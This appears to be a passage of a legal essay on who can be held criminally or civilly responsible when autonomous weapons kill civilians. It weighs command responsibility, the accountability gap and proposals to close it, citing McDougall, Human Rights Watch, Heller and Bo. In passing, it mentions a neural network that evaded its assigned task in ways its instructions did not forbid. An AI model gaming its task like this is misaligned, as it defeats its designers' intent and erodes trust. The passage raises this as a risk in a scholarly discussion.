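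The purpose requirement is harder to overcome. An engineer may know that an army is using the software to hunt civilians and still deliver the next version only to get paid. Rethinking SLIC's post *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* argues that commentators wrongly treat this requirement as the only mental element for complicity under the Statute. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and it requires only that they contribute intentionally and know that the group intends the crime. Katanga was convicted under this provision, partly for his role in supplying the attackers with weapons. It could cover the engineer who keeps delivering updates, but not a developer whose honest mistake leads to deaths, because then no group intended a crime. Ordinary accessory liability has a similar limit, since there must be a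 crime to assist.

### Command responsibility

Commanders who order a crime are liable for the order. Command responsibility makes them liable for failing to deal with crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes, the commander knew or should have known about them, and the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Many writers on autonomous weapons find the doctrine attractive because "should have known" is a negligence standard, far lower than virtual certainty. Bo and colleagues cite the 2017 chapter among the works that present command responsibility as a solution to the accountability gap.

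Command responsibility works well when the subordinate is a person. If an operator enters unlawful parameters and the commander ignores clear signs of it, the operator is guilty of the attack and the commander may be guilty of failing to stop it. Even then, convicting the commander is not easy. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because he was a remote commander.

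Command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate. If the supposed subordinate is a weapon, there is no crime for the commander to prevent, because a machine has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Nobody can punish the machine afterwards either. Some writers nevertheless compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to a commander's relationship with a soldier. Governments in the Geneva talks, however, have agreed on the principles that accountability cannot pass to machines and that people should not treat such weapons as if they were human.

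The concept of effective control is also difficult to apply to machines, because commanders control soldiers through orders, training and discipline. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), writing about autonomous cyber weapons, would require commanders to monitor the weapon constantly in real time and be able to change its instructions and abort its mission. They would also expect commanders to keep up with the technology, so a commander who neglected an available software update that improved the weapon's accuracy could be negligent. But an anti-radar weapon that has lost its link, or never had one, would fail their test of control. A commander could then escape this form of liability by choosing a weapon that nobody can supervise, although that choice may breach the duty to take precautions.

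West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, is more optimistic. West asks whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon worked, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and with the law, and responded properly if it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it. If any answer is no "and a war crime ensues", West holds the commander liable, either directly or through command responsibility. These are the right questions to ask a commander before a launch, but they are not enough to establish guilt, because a war crime ensues only if somebody had the necessary mental element. A commander who never tried to learn how the weapon worked was negligent, but under Article 28 a negligent commander is guilty only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator acted in good faith, the ICC could convict neither of them, though a court-martial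 might still punish the commander's carelessness under national law.

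## Is there an accountability gap when nobody intended the harm?

Suppose nobody was even careless. An autonomous weapon has passed its review and done well in testing, and the commander who launches it has taken every feasible precaution. The weapon then does something nobody predicted and kills civilians before anyone can stop it. McDougall uses a scenario like this, set in a possibly distant future, to ask whether anyone could be held accountable for the deaths when no human has obviously done wrong.

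Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that almost certainly nobody could be held criminally responsible if a fully autonomous weapon attacked civilians without anyone intending it. The attack may look exactly like a war crime, but there is no person who chose the target, as there is when a soldier shoots at civilians, for a court to try. The operator and the programmer did not mean to kill civilians and may not have foreseen that the weapon would. Command responsibility does not apply either, because it requires a guilty subordinate.

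Lawsuits would probably fail too. In the United States, the armed forces are immune from claims over combat, acts abroad and policy decisions such as the choice of weapons. Contractors who build to government specifications have similar protection. A fund could pay victims without proof of fault, but Human Rights Watch does not count this as accountability because it would not deter anyone or involve condemning the wrong. The organization therefore wants states to ban the weapons.

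Crootof (2016) agrees with much of this argument. In *War Torts*, Crootof thinks autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof's examples are large-scale, such as the sinking of a cruise ship or the downing of a passenger jet. But Crootof adds that no one should be criminally liable in such cases, since criminal law is for people who have done something morally wrong.

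### The comparison with a malfunction

Henderson, Keane and Liddy also accept that nobody will be criminally responsible for some deaths. According to McDougall, who cites pages 361, 363 and 369 of the chapter, they compare an unpredictable autonomous weapon with a conventional weapon that malfunctions or has an inherent failure rate. Nobody could prosecute the resulting civilian deaths as war crimes in either case. By this comparison, autonomy has not created a new problem, since armies have always used weapons that sometimes fail.

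This is right as a point of criminal law. The mental element is the same whatever the weapon, and a commander who neither intended nor foresaw the deaths lacks it. It is less clear that the two risks are alike in other ways.

A missile's makers can measure its failure rate by firing a sample. A faulty fin or fuse fails about as often over a town as over a test range, and a missile that loses its guidance may well come down in an empty field. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target still has working guidance, so it delivers the warhead accurately to the wrong people. How often this happens depends on what is in the area. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, a weapon with no broken parts mistakes a house for a sniper's position, fires a rocket-propelled grenade at it and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought there would have known that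 glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper, but nobody had programmed the weapon to consider glare.

Wood thinks that the targeting errors of a reliable system are fairly predictable. If planners know that an anti-tank weapon may attack civilian construction vehicles, they can check whether there are any in the area. This works for weapons that look for something narrow, such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank, and their targeting errors can be compared fairly well to a failure rate. It works less well for software that has learned from examples, because the software may rely on features that nobody chose. McDougall mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The network avoided its task in ways that its instructions did not rule out. Planners cannot check an area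 for objects that a weapon would mistake for a tank if they do not know what those objects are.

A software fault can also affect every weapon that runs the software. Paul Scharre, quoted by McDougall, warns of "large numbers of autonomous weapons failing simultaneously". As an invented example, suppose that an army launches 200 weapons a day and that each has an independent 1% chance of attacking civilians by mistake. That would mean about two such attacks a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day would be about one in 25,000. If all 200 instead share a fault that appears only in certain weather, which occurs on one day in a hundred, the long-run average is still two a day, but all 200 weapons attack civilians on the same day. A commander who had watched the weapons for a month would probably have seen no mistakes.

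After the first incident, however, the shared software makes it easier to hold people responsible. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model. It should usually count as notice about every robot of that model, because identical software will probably make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas one soldier's crime is fairly weak evidence of how the rest of the platoon will behave. A commander who hears of the mistake and keeps launching is no longer in the innocent scenario. Such notice protects civilians much less if all the weapons fail within the same hour, or if an update has replaced the old fault with a new one.

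A commander cannot know beforehand about a fault that no test revealed. The law allows for this through the Rendulic Rule, which Wood cites. It comes from a case decided after the Second World War, and under it courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. But a commander may well know that the weapon was tested in open country and is going into a city. Planners know roughly how large the risk is with an ordinary missile, but in this case they know that nobody has measured it. That is a reason not to launch, and a commander who ignores it has been careless even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake.

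### Is it unlawful to launch an unpredictable weapon?

Dunlap (2016), in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, goes further than the 2017 chapter. Replying directly to Human Rights Watch, Dunlap argues that existing law has the tools to hold people to account. On this view, a commander commits a punishable breach by deploying a weapon that he or she expects to launch attacks "unforeseeably".

Tim McFarland reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 doctoral thesis, which McDougall quotes. He argued that if nobody has enough control over a weapon to be accountable for what it attacks, then nobody was able to take the precautions the law requires, and using the weapon was unlawful from the start. If somebody did take those precautions, that person had control, so there is no accountability gap. Henderson, Keane and Liddy treat deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible as an ordinary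 feature of war, but on McFarland's argument such deaths should hardly ever happen. McDougall points out that the thesis later describes very autonomous weapons for which no individual would be criminally responsible, without explaining how this fits with the earlier argument.

McDougall rejects the dilemma. No software test can cover everything, and the law does not demand perfection, so a commander could lawfully launch a well-tested weapon that later behaves in a way nobody expected. The operator would also lack the mental element because the weapon's behavior was unpredictable. Even Michael Schmitt, who wrote in 2013 that robots "will not 'go rogue'", conceded two years later that a very advanced learning system might learn the wrong lesson. An expert had told him that this was not possible in the near future but nobody could rule it out altogether.

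McDougall has the stronger argument, at least for hidden faults. Dunlap's claim is about weapons whose users expect them to be unpredictable, so it does not cover users with good evidence that their weapon is reliable. Since a failure to take precautions is not in itself a crime, McFarland's argument can show that somebody broke the law without providing grounds for prosecution.

McDougall may be too generous to the weapons on one point. She would tolerate errors in a lawful weapon only in cases that humans also find hard, such as deciding whether someone is taking a direct part in the fighting. Image-recognition software often fails on things that no person would get wrong. If testers find such errors, her own condition counts against deploying the weapon. The accountability gap she describes is therefore narrower than it first appears, and covers mostly faults that competent testers looked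 for and did not find.

### Does the gap justify a ban?

McDougall accepts that there can be a gap but thinks it has very little bearing on whether to ban the weapons. Every war crime in the Rome Statute that concerns a particular weapon is based on an earlier prohibition in the law of armed conflict. States should decide first whether conduct is acceptable and then whether to punish it. Banning a weapon because criminal law does not cover all of its accidents reverses that order, and the same reasoning would justify banning human soldiers, who also kill civilians without committing crimes. If states decide that somebody must always answer for such deaths, they can amend criminal law to require it. The hard choice is whether they can tolerate the risk to civilians and, if so, whom they would make responsible for it.

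Human Rights Watch could reply that the threat of punishment deters people, but it deters only those who could have acted differently. It might stop a commander from launching an untested weapon, which is a good reason to punish recklessness more widely, but it cannot prevent deaths from a fault that careful people could not have found. The better argument for a ban in those cases is that there might be too many such deaths.

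Heller, then special adviser on war crimes to the ICC's prosecutor, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that accountability gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that exist with human soldiers, which are already large. A soldier who destroys an ambulance honestly believing it is a tank has committed no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters. For Heller, the critical question is whether autonomous weapons will make such mistakes more often than soldiers do. He expects that in time they will make fewer, since they do not get tired, frightened or angry.

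Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find a culprit. In his example, a weapon misidentifies police uniforms as military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it knew nothing of the problem, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Such a conviction looks doubtful under the Rome Statute, because the officer committed no crime for the programmer to assist.

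The comparison should also account for how often armies attack. If soldiers mistakenly hit civilians in 2% of attacks and autonomous weapons do so in 1%, but cheap weapons let an army attack five times as often, there will be two and a half times as many mistakes. More civilians would die with nobody to blame, even though each attack would be safer.

Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (May 2025), rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. There are no good statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, so a machine's error rate can't be compared with theirs. Bo's main objection is that human and machine errors are hard to separate. People label the training data and choose what counts as a target, and software increasingly suggests targets for people to approve. An officer's mistake may result from a software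 error, which in turn came from an assumption made by the people who trained the software.

Bo's main examples are Israeli systems that recommend targets for humans to approve, so they are not autonomous weapons. One of them, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. A source told *+972 Magazine* that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Gerald Mako, puts the reported error rate at 10%. If commanders knew of such a rate and carried on, the harm was foreseeable. The obstacle to prosecution would be that the Rome Statute generally does not punish recklessness, though states could change that.

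This is the more persuasive part of Bo's case against treating the gap as inevitable. Bo attributes it partly to a law aimed at intended harm and partly to governments that have little wish to investigate unintended harm. As machines do more of the work, she expects courts to look more at failures to supervise and at risks people knew about. The wrong person could still be blamed. As automated systems took over more of the flying of aircraft, people kept blaming pilots for accidents they had less and less power to prevent. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Her reply is strong against the claim that machines will obviously leave a smaller gap, but the lack of statistics equally weakens the claim that the gap will be larger. A wider law on recklessness would still not cover people who took no unreasonable risk.

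### Who else could answer for the deaths?

Most proposals for closing the gap assign responsibility to someone with more influence over the weapon than the person who switches it on. Peter Margulies, in another chapter of the 2017 Handbook, would extend command responsibility to the supervision of machines and require "dynamic diligence" from commanders. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy and field the weapons responsible, and Neha Jain the commander who authorises their use in a particular operation. Hin-Yan Liu would make it a crime to introduce such weapons at all. The table follows McDougall's account of these four proposals and adds the responsibility of states.

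| Proposal | Whom it reaches | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic diligence (Margulies) | Commanders who fail to monitor the weapon and keep its limits up to date | Harm that happens despite proper supervision |
| Procurement responsibility (Corn) | Officials who miss foreseeable failures in reviewing and testing the weapon | Faults that a competent review would also miss |
| Liability for authorising use (Jain) | A commander who should have noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Risks that a reasonable commander would not notice |
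| A crime of introducing the weapon (Liu) | Whoever brings it into use, with no need to prove fault | Very little, but it amounts to a ban |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces used the weapon | Individual guilt, and accidents in which nobody broke a rule |

Margulies's proposal would demand a lot of commanders, who would need technical expertise and a dedicated command structure. People would have to monitor the weapon in real time, and the weapon would have to be able to trigger a human review. Commanders would also set limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm, and review the results often. A weapon with no link to an operator could not meet these conditions, so the proposal would also restrict which weapons armies may use.

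Corn and Jain have the advantage of looking at decisions made calmly and in advance, with documents a court can read. Both hope that the threat of liability would make officials more careful even if prosecutions were rare. Jain's test requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, which partly addresses the worry about scapegoats. But McDougall notes that both proposals depend on somebody having been careless, so neither covers cases where everyone was careful. Liu's proposal does, by punishing people who may have done nothing wrong except use the weapon. If states think that using the weapon is wrong in itself, it would be more honest to ban it than to punish its users.

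Lieber Institute contributor Mako argues that command responsibility could already make a commander liable for deploying a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects. But Mako concedes that the doctrine hardly applies to machines, which is why Margulies proposes to revise it. Justice in Conflict adds that asking what a commander "should have known" assumes an understanding of these systems that commanders may not have. Training could provide some of that understanding, and a duty to be trained would be easier to enforce than a duty to foresee harm.

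Governments have not adopted any of these crimes. The United States maintains that existing law is enough if states review their weapons properly, while Mako counts more than 120 countries that support a new treaty. West reports that commanders are asked to "exercise appropriate care" under a US-developed political declaration on military AI. Canada leads a working group on applying the declaration's accountability principles. The declaration is not binding, so a commander who ignores it faces no penalty under it.

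State responsibility is the most promising of the existing routes, though it serves a different purpose. Human Rights Watch accepts that a violation could be assigned to the state "relatively easily", and McDougall sees no special difficulty, because a state can break international law without anyone having intended it. Mako argues that a machine's unpredictable acts are hard to attribute to a state, but attribution should not be the problem, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and those forces launched the weapon.

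It is harder to show that the state broke a rule. Article 57 requires only what is feasible, so if everyone took every feasible precaution, the state may have complied too. Victims who sue may also be blocked by state immunity, or find that the weapon's design and training data are classified. A state can still choose to pay compensation. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. No court tried any of the crew. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.
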